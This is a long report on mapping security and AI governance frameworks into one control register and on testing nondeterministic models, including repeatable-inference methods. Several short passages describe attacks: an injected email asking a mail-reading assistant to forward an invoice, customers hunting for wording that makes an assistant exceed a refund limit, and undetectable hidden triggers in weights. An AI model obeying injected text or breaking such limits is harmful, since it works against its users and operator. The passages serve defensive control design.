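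The operator of a chat window can limit the length of a message and reject damaged files, but can't tell from the text alone whether an input is valid, because a sentence that is harmless from a user may be an attack when it appears inside a document. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* covers an older form of this attack, in which a program builds a command from text that an attacker supplied, and another program interprets part of that text as an instruction. Programmers can prevent this by encoding the text so that the second program treats it as data.

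Language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, because the system prompt, the user's question and any web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. An email that reads "please forward the last invoice to this address" is a valid email, but an assistant that reads the user's mail might obey it. SI-10(6) reads, in full, "Prevent untrusted data injections", but no filter yet does that reliably for a language model.

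SI-10(3) comes closer to requiring determinism than any other control in these families. It requires a system to respond to invalid inputs "in a predictable and documented manner", and an older edition on STIG Viewer calls unpredictable behaviour in this situation a "common vulnerability". A predictable response can still vary, though. A chatbot that rejects malformed requests in different words each time is predictable enough if its documentation says that it will reject them.

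Identifying invalid inputs is harder. NIST has proposed SI-10(3) for its overlay on predictive AI. Of the two examples in the outline, a pump sensor has a sensible range of readings, but a job applicant's CV can contain almost anything. Many companies will never have to work out how this enhancement applies to them, because FedRAMP includes SI-10 in its two stricter baselines but doesn't include SI-10(3) in any.

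Checks on size, format and source are still worth running. They won't block every attack, so the company also has to limit what the model can do when one gets through.

### Another assessor gets the same result

In 2008, NIST promoted standard procedures as a way to make assessments "more consistent, comparable, and repeatable", and it also called the methodology in its 2021 draft "repeatable". If an assessment is repeatable, an auditor who doubts a result can repeat the procedure and expect the same result.

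Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 14 of 1,000 test prompts, and an outside assessor runs the same prompts on the same model and counts 19. Random variation could explain the difference. If every prompt has the same small chance of a harmful answer, two honest testers will differ by five or more roughly four times in ten. A count of 60 would be very unlikely under the same assumption, and the assessor should then check whether the two runs used a different filter, prompt or grader.

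Assessors can and should still insist on a repeatable procedure, even though a model's answers may vary between runs. The procedure should use the same prompts, settings and grading rules each time, and both sides should agree in advance how much the results may differ. The assessor can also check the developer's count of harmful answers exactly by recounting them from the saved answers. If the two counts differ, randomness in the model cannot explain the difference.

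### A failure can be reproduced and traced to one cause

SI-2(7) requires an organisation to "identify underlying causes of issues or failures", act on them and monitor whether the action works. Engineers normally start by reproducing the failure, although the text doesn't require it. They then change one thing and close the ticket when the failure stops.

If a pharmacy's chatbot tells one customer to double a dose, an engineer might send the same conversation 50 times and get 50 sensible answers. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, there was a 95% chance of that result, so the engineer has learned almost nothing. Another 50 clean runs after a repair would be almost no evidence that the repair worked.

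Even if the log is detailed enough to replay the bad answer, the engineer may not find a single cause. Training gave the answer a one-in-a-thousand chance, a random draw selected it, and the output filter did not block it. The company could call any of these the root cause, though blaming the random draw would make little sense.

Root cause analysis still works for a faulty chip or an unapproved prompt. For other failures, the company can list the contributing conditions, act on those it controls, and compare the failure rate before and after. The monitoring step in SI-2(7) suits this approach.

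### Requirements or habits?

There is a good case that the frameworks never assumed determinism. SP 800-53 deals with chance in several controls. SI-13 requires organisations to determine the "mean time to failure" of components, which is a statistic. SI-3 requires them to address false positives from malware scanners, and SI-8(3) covers spam filters with a "learning capability", whose behaviour can be expected to change over time. NIST also cautions that trying to re-identify people in an anonymised dataset "cannot prove" on its own that the anonymisation is sufficient. The same caution applies when a tester tries and fails to trick a chatbot.

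The management frameworks are even less affected by nondeterminism. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies processes and the AI RMF, as Dhiman notes, specifies outcomes. Neither depends on a model giving the same answer twice, so a committee can review evaluation results reported as percentages.

Ordinary software varies as well. In a web shop that runs on 300 servers, either of two orders for the last pair of shoes may arrive first, and engineers have long put up with tests that fail one day and pass the next. SI-10(4) requires organisations to account for "timing interactions among system components". Auditors have coped with this, so variation alone should not prevent an audit. But the shop must sell the shoes only once, whichever order arrives first, and an engineer can write that rule down and test it. With a chatbot, however, the content itself varies, and often there is no single correct answer to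 compare it with.

On balance, the assumption of a deterministic system lies mainly in the usual test methods, which compare a result with a single expected answer. For automated assessment, NIST breaks controls into small statements and links them to "defect checks" that a machine can run. This suits questions such as whether a network port is closed.

SI-6 requires organisations to verify that their security functions work, and allows shutting the system down as one response to an anomaly. If a company counts a model's refusals as a security function and compares them with a stored answer, it could take its service offline because the model wrote "I can't help" instead of "I cannot help".

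SI-10(3) and SI-15 are exceptions because the difficulty is in the requirements themselves. SI-15 requires output "consistent with the expected content", and nobody can write down the expected content of an open-ended conversation. A deterministic model would have the same problem, because making a model repeatable doesn't produce a list of valid inputs.

A company therefore needs to rewrite some tests. It doesn't need an exemption from its frameworks, and it probably doesn't need a new framework. NIST describes its assessment procedures as a starting point that assessors can tailor, and CA-2 requires a responsible official to approve the assessment plan before the work begins. The company should use that plan to replace "the model refuses" with a refusal rate, because an auditor who first hears about the rate after a failed test will suspect it is an excuse.

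### Which controls need a different test

The company can sort its controls by what testing can establish about each one. Some still suit an exact test, which anyone can repeat with the same result. Others need a statistical test, which measures a rate over many runs. For the rest, no test of the model is good enough, and the company has to rely on another mechanism.

| Commitment | Approach | What to do |
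|---|---|---|
| Only six named engineers can read checkpoints | Exact test | Try to read one from a seventh account |
| Servers load only weights with a valid digital signature | Exact test | Offer a server an altered file |
| Evaluation machines cannot reach the internet | Exact test | Try to connect from inside |
| The model refuses to help build weapons | Statistical test | Measure refusals over many prompts and runs |
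| The output filter blocks abusive text | Statistical test | Measure what it misses and what it blocks wrongly |
| Answers stay accurate after an update | Statistical test | Compare scores before and after |
| The assistant never refunds more than €500 without a person's approval | Different mechanism | Enforce the limit in the payment system |
| The assistant never shows one customer another's records | Different mechanism | Give it access only to the current customer's records |
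| The weights contain no hidden trigger | Different mechanism | Restrict who can alter the training data and weights |

The first three commitments can be tested exactly because ordinary software enforces them. The login system either admits the seventh engineer or doesn't, regardless of how the model behaves. The result holds only until somebody changes the configuration, and the network test may need unusual tools on a large training cluster, but the model's randomness causes neither problem.

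A statistical test works when the company can tolerate some failures and the test inputs resemble real ones. It is a poor way to check the refund limit. If the assistant breaks the limit once in a million conversations, testers would need millions of runs to have a good chance of noticing. A customer trying to cheat the shop will also search for wording that works, so the failure rate on the company's own test prompts may be a weak predictor of the rate under attack.

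Moving the limit into the payment system solves both problems. The model can then request any refund, but the payment system will reject anything over €500 that lacks approval. An assessor can test this exactly by sending an unapproved request for €501. The same approach works for customer records, though it is less convenient for the company because an assistant that can access only one customer's records cannot compare that customer with others.

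A single control in the catalogue may need more than one approach. Under SI-15, a program can check exactly whether an answer has the right format, but only a statistical test will show how often answers are abusive. If the output must never contain a password, the company should keep passwords away from the model.

Hidden triggers are the hardest case in the table. Restricting access to the data and weights makes a trigger less likely, and an assessor can test those restrictions exactly. But they don't protect against a trigger that was already in data the company downloaded, and no test can prove that the finished model has no trigger.

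## Combining the frameworks into one set of controls

The frontier developer in the earlier example ended up with two ISO standards, a SOC 2 report, NIST's catalogue, the EU code and two state laws. Several of these contain much the same requirements. If a different team responds to each one, the company will probably write five versions of its rule about who may read checkpoints, and they will diverge over time. The alternative is a control register, a single list in which each control appears once, with links to every requirement it helps to meet.

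A crosswalk is a table that links the requirements of one framework to those of another. Crosswalks are tedious to make and easy to get wrong, because two frameworks can cover the same topic but require different things.

### Choose a backbone

The backbone is the framework whose structure the company uses for its own register. There are three main candidates.

*AI Governance Framework Adoption in Cloud-Native AI Systems* (Koneru, 2026) recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as the main framework, with NIST's AI RMF for identifying and assessing risks. Dhiman suggests the same arrangement and adds the EU AI Act as the legal minimum. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has most of the reviews and audits it needs. However, the ISO clauses are too general to test a training cluster against, so the company would have to write or borrow nearly all its technical controls.

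By contrast, SP 800-53's controls are specific enough to test, but until NIST publishes the overlay for AI developers, the company has to write its own additions, especially on evaluation. Some existing material links SP 800-53 to AI controls. For example, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists eleven controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix beside AC-2, the SP 800-53 control for account management. The list doesn't show how the eleven relate to AC-2, so somebody still has to read them all, and the alliance has since released a newer version of its matrix.

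A ready-made matrix saves the most work. The alliance's matrix comes with a questionnaire, guidelines for implementers and auditors, and mappings to six frameworks, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). It also shows which party in the supply chain is responsible for each control. But the company then relies on someone else's judgements, including the alliance's generous ratings of ISO/IEC 42001.

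The frontier developer should probably use SP 800-53 as its backbone and run the register inside its ISO management system, since it needs both anyway and they serve different purposes. The fifteen-person company in Dublin is better off with a shortened version of the ready-made matrix. A company with ISO certificates and no federal customers can start from the ISO clauses and borrow wording from SP 800-53 for its cluster. These are judgements, since neither Koneru nor Dhiman offers data on which backbone works best. Changing the backbone later means redoing every link, so the choice deserves a few days' thought.

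### Break requirements into statements that someone can test

A single control often contains several requirements. The first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) requires companies to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" their audit policies, and to review them every year and after significant changes. If the register has only one line for this control, the assessor has to pass or fail all of these requirements together, even if a company has a well-written policy that nobody follows.

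Three lines would work better:

- Management has approved an audit policy.
- Staff follow it.
- Someone has reviewed it in the past twelve months and after every significant change.

Giving each verb its own line would be excessive. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's method for crosswalks, advises against always mapping at the lowest level, because this can take impractically long and produce detail that nobody wants. Practitioners usually call the guide IR 8477.

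A workable rule is to split a requirement wherever two parts could have different owners or different test results. For example, "The company evaluates every model and blocks any that fails" needs two lines because the evaluation requires a statistical test and the block requires an exact one.

### Map the statements

IR 8477 offers several styles of mapping. The simplest records only that two items are related. The set theory style, which is more useful for a register, has five relationships. Suppose a company has this control: "The release manager approves every model before production, and staff keep the approval for two years." The table compares it with five invented clauses.

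| Clause | Relationship of clause to control | Does the control meet the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| The release manager must approve every model before production, and staff must keep the approval for two years | Equal | Yes |
| A manager must approve every model before production | Subset | Yes |
| The release manager must approve every model before production, staff must keep the approval for two years, and customers must receive notice | Superset | In part; the notice is missing |
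| A manager must approve every model before production and every change to a system prompt | Intersects | In part; the prompts are missing |
| Staff must lock the server room | None | No |

The second clause is a subset of the control, so the control covers it completely. If the control were a subset of the clause, it would cover only part of the clause, and anyone who mistook this case for the first would record a gap as a pass.

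The mapper also has to choose whether to compare the requirements' wording (a syntactic comparison), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks, whose requirements on identities and credentials are nearly identical, but one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The two requirements intersect in a syntactic comparison, but they are equal in a semantic one if both frameworks use the two words for the same people. A functional comparison is usually the right one for a control register, because an auditor wants to know what the company does.

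According to the guide, mappers should first write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it links and in which direction, and how complete it will be. They should then map a sample and have another expert review it, which limits the effect of one person's bias. One example of such bias comes from the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a catalogue of controls that its publisher maps to other frameworks. In a note on clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, SCF's mapper dismisses the mention of climate change as political and advises organisations with serious climate concerns to avoid AI entirely. A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification still has to address the clause.

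A blank in a mapping may be a gap or a deliberate choice. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its matrix with AIUC-1, another set of AI controls, and found that many of the unmatched controls covered matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other frameworks. A company that treated these blanks as gaps would waste effort. But seven of the unmatched controls were real additions specific to AI, including controls on prompt injection and on safe file formats for models, and a company that ignored every blank would miss them.

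### Why "intersects" does not mean "satisfied"

Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies the method to ISO/IEC 42001. Here are some of its rows for the standard's annex of controls, all based on a functional comparison.

| ISO/IEC 42001 control | SCF control | Relationship | Strength out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.5 AI system deployment | IAO-01: run assessment and authorisation controls | Subset | 10 |
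| A.6.2.5 AI system deployment | IAO-07: officially authorise systems before they "go live" | Intersects | 5 |
| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | OPS-01.1: document standard operating procedures | Intersects | 5 |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | AST-03.2: track the origin and ownership of assets and changes to them | Intersects | 5 |
| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | TPM-05.4: keep a matrix dividing controls between the company and its suppliers | Intersects | 5 |

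SCF marks none of the annex's controls as equal to one of its own. It labels most rows "intersects" and a few "subset", and some headings have no match.

A company that authorises every AI system before it goes live, as IAO-07 requires, has met part of ISO control A.6.2.5, but the row in the mapping doesn't show which part. The mapping also links A.6.2.5 to five other controls by "intersects", on subjects such as technical verification and AI testing. It refers readers to the licensed standard instead of reproducing the ISO text, which the company needs to work out what is still missing.

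The logging row is worse, because SCF links the ISO control on event logs to six of its own controls and none of them is about logging. They cover topics such as operating procedures, product management and documentation, and they are the same six that SCF lists for technical documentation. This looks like a copying mistake, though it may have been intentional. Either way, a company that read "intersects" as "satisfied" could write an operating manual and mark the event log control as met without logging any events.

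The strength scores don't help much. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* describes a scale from 1 (nominal) to 10 (strong), but every "intersects" row for the annex has a 5. The mapping for the official authorisation of a new system gets the same score as the doubtful link between event logs and operating procedures.

Even when the ISO control is mapped as a "subset" of IAO-01, a company can meet IAO-01 without meeting the ISO control. IAO-01 is so broad that almost any check before deployment falls under it, so a company could have a good assessment programme for its servers and laptops and never assess a model. The ISO control is met only if the company's own version of IAO-01 covers everything the ISO control requires.

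On another page, Secure Controls Framework says that one of its controls can "simultaneously satisfy requirements across dozens of laws, regulations and frameworks". That can be true of equal and subset rows. For the intersecting rows, which make up most of this mapping, the claim is at best a reason to read both texts. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style mainly for pairs of documents with few intersecting rows, because "intersects" shows that two requirements overlap but not how. For each intersecting row it keeps, the company should add a sentence on what its control does not cover, then extend the control or write a second one.

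### Merge only true equivalents

Two controls belong on one line of the register if they require the same action, on the same systems, to the same standard. If they differ only in strictness, the company can often operate the stricter one and link both clauses to it. For example, a company can use New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports in California too, with a shorter deadline for imminent dangers. But it should list the two legal clauses separately in the register, because the reports go to different authorities and either legislature may change its definition of an incident.

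Taking the stricter rule doesn't work when two requirements conflict. A security rule may require the company to keep request logs for a year, while a customer's contract requires it to delete conversations after 30 days. IR 8477 labels this kind of relationship "contrary" in another of its mapping styles. If the security rule allows it, the company could keep the times and account numbers for a year and delete the text after 30 days. Otherwise, it has to renegotiate the contract.

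Every link back to a source should include the source's version. SCF's March 2026 mapping marks the ISO clause on AI risk assessment as a subset of control RSK-01. The wording in SCF's next release, shown in STIG Viewer's *Risk Management Program*, adds that risk controls must align with the organisation's wider risk management and with recognised industry practice. This small change probably leaves the subset relationship intact, but a company that recorded only "RSK-01" would not know to recheck it.

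### One control from start to finish

"Only an approved model version reaches production" sounds like a finished control, but three of its words need definitions.

A "version" has to include the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. "Production" should include trials with 1% of users, and probably the company's internal chatbot too. "Approved" should mean that a named person has signed off on a specific set of files after seeing the evaluation results. If the approval names only "the June model", people may later disagree about which files it covered.

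With those definitions, the frontier developer's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Production servers load only model versions on the approved list |
| Owner | Head of the serving platform, by name |
| Infrastructure covered | The evaluation pipeline, where approvals originate; the store that holds approved files; all production servers |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, A.6.2.5 | Intersects; a separate record covers the rest of the deployment process |
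| SP 800-53 Rev. 5, CM-3 | Intersects; CM-3 also covers changes to other parts of the system |
| SP 800-53 Rev. 5, SI-7 | Intersects; SI-7 also covers firmware and other software |
| The company's published safety framework, version 3 | Equal; the company copied its promise into the control |
| Type of test | Exact |
| Test | Offer a server an unapproved version, then an approved version with one number changed; it must reject both |
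| Evidence | Signed approvals with file hashes, a daily list of the hashes on each server, and the log of rejected files |
| Next review | In six months, or after a change to any source |

The release manager signs the approvals, but the head of the serving platform owns this control because only that person can make the servers reject anything that has not been approved. A separate record, owned by the head of evaluation, covers whether the model deserved approval and uses a statistical test.

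The link to the company's own safety framework is easy to forget. California's law makes that framework binding, so a sentence the communications team wrote for a website can become a legal duty. Someone should read the published text line by line and enter each promise in the register.

The links also work in reverse, so if NIST revises SI-7, the company can search the register for every control that cites it. If an engineer wants to drop a control they think is pointless, the record shows who would object.

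### Divide the duties between companies

Often no single company can operate the whole control. A bank's chatbot may use a model from one company, running on servers that belong to another. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance has a role for each of the three companies. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) adds a fourth supplier, the company whose platform integrates models for other businesses. The bank's chatbot doesn't use one, so a reasonable division has three columns:

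| Subject | Cloud operator | Model developer | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Guards the site and replaces faulty chips | Checks the operator's audit reports | Asks the developer for proof of those checks |
| Weights | Keeps the developer's storage separate from other customers' | Decides who can read the weights and approves each version | Chooses a version and tests it in the product |
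| Prompts and filters | No role | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Writes the system prompt and checks inputs and outputs |
| Users' data | Supplies encryption and access tools | Protects requests that reach the model | Limits which records the chatbot can retrieve |
| Incidents | Reports break-ins and outages to the developer | Reports model failures to regulators and builders | Reports harm to users and sends the developer the logs |

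The developer therefore approves the model, and the bank approves the combination of that model with the bank's own prompt, filters and data. If the developer then replaces the model but keeps the old name, the bank's approval no longer applies, and the bank may not know about the change. The bank's contract with the developer should require dated version names and advance notice of changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that contracts contain the customer's audit requirements for vendors, so a verbal assurance won't be enough.

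A large developer that does all three jobs itself still needs the table, with teams in place of companies. Koneru recommends using a RACI chart to settle ownership before any mapping. The chart lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. Several people can be responsible for a control, but only one should be accountable, because two accountable people may each assume that the other is watching it.

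### Duplicate thresholds and missing owners

A control register that looks complete can still fail if its controls set conflicting limits. Suppose the evaluation team follows the company's safety framework and blocks any model that gives harmful answers to more than 1% of test prompts. The serving team writes its own release check from a customer's contract and sets the limit at 2%. A model that scores 1.5% fails the first control and passes the second. Under pressure to launch, somebody will use the 2% limit to justify releasing it. An auditor who later finds both limits will record a failure even if the model was harmless.

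The company can keep both numbers if they apply to different systems, such as a general chatbot and a tool for trained chemists. Otherwise it should keep only one. Searching the register for controls with the same subject and different numbers finds most of these conflicts, but only if every team uses the register. Dhiman argues that separate compliance programmes lead to duplicate controls and fragmented accountability. This is plausible, but he gives no figures on how often it happens and leaves measuring it to future work.

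Missing owners are harder to find because there is no record to search for. They are likely at the handover from training to serving. The training team protects checkpoints on the cluster, and the serving team protects the files on its servers. To move a model between the two, an engineer copies the weights to a temporary store, converts them to a format that runs faster, and copies them to the servers. Neither team thinks of the temporary store as its own. Six months later, it may hold complete copies of four models, readable by everyone who ever worked on a launch.

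A second problem is that the converted files on the servers have a different hash from the version the evaluators tested. If the conversion also rounds the weights to fewer digits, the model may behave differently. Somebody has to decide whether the old approval covers the new files. In the worked record, the servers would correctly reject the files until then, despite the inconvenience.

Under the alliance's guidance, evidence should stay traceable "between model versions, training data, and deployed systems", which is impossible if nobody recorded the conversion. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, lists the model provider and model serving as separate roles in its framework for sharing responsibility. A developer that does both should document the roles separately and make one person accountable for everything in between. A good way to find gaps in responsibility is to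 trace one real model from its last checkpoint to a user's screen and identify who would be held responsible at each step if the file leaked.

### What a crosswalk cannot merge

Dhiman has proposed a taxonomy that combines ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act. It has five layers, each of which is a question one can ask of all three:

1. What is the framework for? (normative purpose)
2. What does it govern? (governance subject)
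3. How does it define and assess risk? (risk logic)
4. What does it require? (control architecture)
5. What proof does it produce? (evidence and assurance)

The controls fall into eight domains: accountability, risk and impact assessment, data, transparency and records, human oversight, robustness and security, monitoring after release, and suppliers and general-purpose models. Dhiman expects these domains to stay the same when deadlines and annexes change.

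The layers link a principle to a piece of evidence. In Dhiman's example, protection against discrimination leads to a company policy on fairness, then a method for measuring bias, then the AI Act's data requirements, and finally a written bias evaluation. An auditor can trace the chain back from the evaluation to the principle.

The domains suit an AI product better than a data centre. Most controls on a training cluster would fall under robustness and security, so a company with its own cluster needs to subdivide that domain, perhaps by the control families in SP 800-53. Dhiman illustrates the taxonomy with two invented cases, a medical tool and a credit-scoring system, and acknowledges that nobody has validated it in a field study.

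The argument about what cannot be merged is probably the most valuable part. The three frameworks differ in legal status and in what they govern. The Act applies to particular systems and the companies behind them, the AI RMF to the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard to the organisation. They also define risk differently. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses, but a bank that follows the AI RMF might test the same system and find little remaining risk. Dhiman wants the register to record both the Act's classification and the bank's assessment, because a good test result doesn't take the system off the list.

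A register with several verdicts on the same system isn't really unified, but it saves effort because the assessments share work and evidence. One bias evaluation can support all three assessments even if they reach different conclusions.

The most serious mistake is to treat a certificate as legal compliance. For example, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might mark every linked article of the AI Act as "covered". Dhiman calls this "a category error with liability consequences". A regulator examining a credit-scoring system will ask whether its training data was suitable and whether a person could overrule it, and the company cannot prove either with a certificate. The register should therefore have a separate line for each legal duty, naming the system or model it applies to and giving evidence about that system or model. The company can list the certificate as supporting evidence,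 but a lawyer should decide whether it has met the duty.

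## Deciding where to require repeatable outputs

A company can turn some of its statistical tests into exact ones by making its model's outputs repeatable. If the same request always produces the same answer, an engineer can replay a failure and an auditor can rerun a test and expect the same text. But repeatability slows the servers down and most requests don't need it, so the company has to decide where it is worth the slowdown.

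### How a busy server changes a word

As the Feynman experiment showed, a model can give different answers even with sampling switched off, because the order of addition affects rounding. The programs that do a model's arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, almost always add in a planned order, but the plan depends on the batch size, meaning how many requests the server is processing together. In September 2025 Thinking Machines showed that a common explanation, that the order varies because a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results as they finish, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

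*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. When a request is alone on the server, the kernel splits the work between two of the GPU's processors. One adds *a* and *b*, the other adds *c* and *d*, and the kernel combines the two results. When four requests arrive together, they keep both processors busy without being split, so each request goes to a single processor, which adds its four numbers from left to right.

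Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4. On the quiet server, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 + 4 makes 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010:

$$(1000+4)+(4+4)\;\rightarrow\;1000+8\;\rightarrow\;1010$$

On the busy server, the computer rounds away each 4 as it arrives:

$$((1000+4)+4)+4\;\rightarrow\;(1000+4)+4\;\rightarrow\;1000+4\;\rightarrow\;1000$$

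Real kernels keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but a large model does billions of additions for every token.

Tiny rounding differences usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a model that has to continue "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". According to *Beyond Reproducibility*, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 vary much less. Rounding therefore has the most effect where the model is least certain of the next word.

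When one word of an answer changes, the rest can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a loaded server. The two answers to each request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately.

Differences in wording are often harmless. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work on an opening that several requests share. Switching it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to school maths problems, depending on the model, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the problems went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right, so these changes largely cancelled out in the average. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied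 only the load on a server and got a different final answer to 33 of 1,319 such problems.

### What repeatability costs

The crudest remedy is to process one request at a time, which wastes most of the GPU's capacity. On one machine, Verma measured 24 tokens per second with single requests and 654 with batches of 32. The alternatives keep batching and control the order of addition another way.

**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In the four-number example, the kernel would always split the work in two, even when splitting is slower. Thinking Machines released a set of these kernels, and the widely used serving engines vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on the same principle. In Thinking Machines' trial with a small model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

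Zhao and colleagues found much larger slowdowns when they tested vLLM's mode on larger models, with throughput (tokens per second across the whole server) falling by up to 74%. In one test, a decoding step, which produces the next token for each of 32 requests, went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. The slowdown affects every user of the server, including those who did not ask for repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang at 931 tokens per second. When one request required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

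LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues released in January 2026, places most of the overhead on the requests that need repeatable outputs. The server generates tokens at full speed but holds them back from the user while it recomputes a recent stretch of the answer in a batch of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, this gave 911 tokens per second. Developers turn the feature on for individual requests by setting a flag.

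The advantage shrinks as more requests set the flag. When every request set it, Gond and colleagues still found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels. The two teams used different models and loads, and each was testing its own system, so a company should run the comparison on its own traffic.

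**CoRun**, the system that Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, makes every decoding batch the same size. The server processes each new prompt separately, then moves the request into a batch with a fixed number of places, such as 256, and fills any empty places with dummy tokens. In most standard kernels, the order of addition depends on the batch size and every place in the batch is handled the same way, so CoRun can keep using them and needs special handling for only a few operations. The decoding step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 with CoRun, and throughput was 15% to 324% higher.

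Padding is wasteful when the server has few requests. CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels with one active request and more than 64 places. It suits an evaluation team running thousands of prompts overnight better than a chatbot with only a few users at a time.

The slowdown from requiring repeatable outputs is shrinking quickly. Detent, from November 2026, lets the engine keep its fast kernels but stops it from choosing among them by batch size. Xin and colleagues measured 4% to 17% more time per token than normal with Detent, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. If other teams get similar results, speed will soon be a weak argument against repeatable outputs. Detent's guarantee holds only while its settings stay the same, which matters for change management because an engineer who retunes them to save money may also change the answers.

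### A promise that an assessor can test

"The model gives consistent answers" is a hopeless control, because nobody can say what would count as a failure. Zhao and colleagues do much better with what they call a determinism contract:

$$Y(x,s;\mathcal{C},p,a)=Y(x,s;\mathcal{C}',p',a')$$

Here $Y$ is the sequence of tokens in the answer, $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the random seed, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of other requests in progress, $p$ is the request's place in the batch, and $a$ is the order in which requests arrived. The equation means that $\mathcal{C}$, $p$ and $a$ can change without changing the answer.

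| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Held fixed | The weights, sampling settings, hardware, software, and the way the GPUs divide up the model's calculations |
| Promised | The same prompt and seed give the same tokens, whatever else the server is doing |
| Excluded | Repeatability across different hardware, kernel versions, number formats or degrees of parallelism (how many GPUs share a calculation) |

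The exclusions make the promise believable. The company can also use them to decide when to check again. If it buys newer GPUs or updates a kernel, its stored reference answers may no longer match new outputs, and staff should generate new ones before an auditor finds the mismatch.

The contract can be tested exactly by sending the same request alone and then alongside many others. Zhao and colleagues did this with 32 prompts on each of three models, with sampling on and a fixed seed, and all the tokens and their probabilities matched. But the answers were at most eight tokens long, whereas Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman first diverged at the 103rd token. Comparing probabilities can expose a difference before any word changes, but a company copying this test should still use answers as long as those its users get. The test also didn't cover arrival order, for which the researchers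 rely on a mathematical proof.

Turning on an engine's deterministic mode does not replace testing it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM's and SGLang's modes, each with two versions of the software for one part of the calculation. On a Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four failed some. One vLLM combination matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the engine split the prompt into pieces of a different size. Qin and colleagues compared the models' raw scores bit by bit, so many of these mismatches may not have changed the output text. Still, a company that cited the mode as its control on the Gemma model would be making a false statement.

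A company might write in its own register, "On evaluation servers running the approved configuration, the same prompt and seed produce the same tokens at any load." That wording doesn't cover a chip that silently miscalculates or require the answer to be right. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output every time.

### Does repeatability hide what users will see?

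*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference hides much of what evaluators need to know. A tester who sees only one fixed answer per prompt may never see a dangerous answer that the model gives one time in fifty. The paper reports that rare harmful outputs appeared only when testers drew many samples and varied the prompts. It adds that repeatability helps attackers, because a trick that works once will work every time.

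This is a strong case against testing a model once at temperature 0, but a much weaker one against CoRun or batch-invariant kernels, which work with sampling on. CoRun's contract includes a seed so that sampled outputs can be repeated. A tester can send the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds, count the dangerous answers, and then replay any of them by reusing its seed. Without repeatability, the tester could still count them, which is all a statistical test requires, but might never see a particular answer again. The paper also distinguishes deliberate sampling from rounding noise, and acknowledges that identical outputs are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

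The point about attackers applies to a service that runs at temperature 0 or lets users choose the seed, but much less to one that draws a new seed for each request.

A company that uses a deterministic mode for evaluation and the standard mode for customers is still evaluating a slightly different system from the one it sells. Verma's caching results suggest that the averages will be close, but those results come from maths problems, and refusals of dangerous requests may not behave the same way. The company should run at least some of its release tests on the configuration that customers will use.

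### Where to require it

Verma distinguishes three levels of reproducibility: identical tokens, task results that stay within a set tolerance, and averages that agree over repeated runs. Only the first needs any of the special methods above. A company could start from these defaults:

| Use | What has to match | Require identical tokens? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying incidents | The answer the user received | Only for products where one bad answer can do serious harm | A flag on those requests, set in advance; save the answers from the others |
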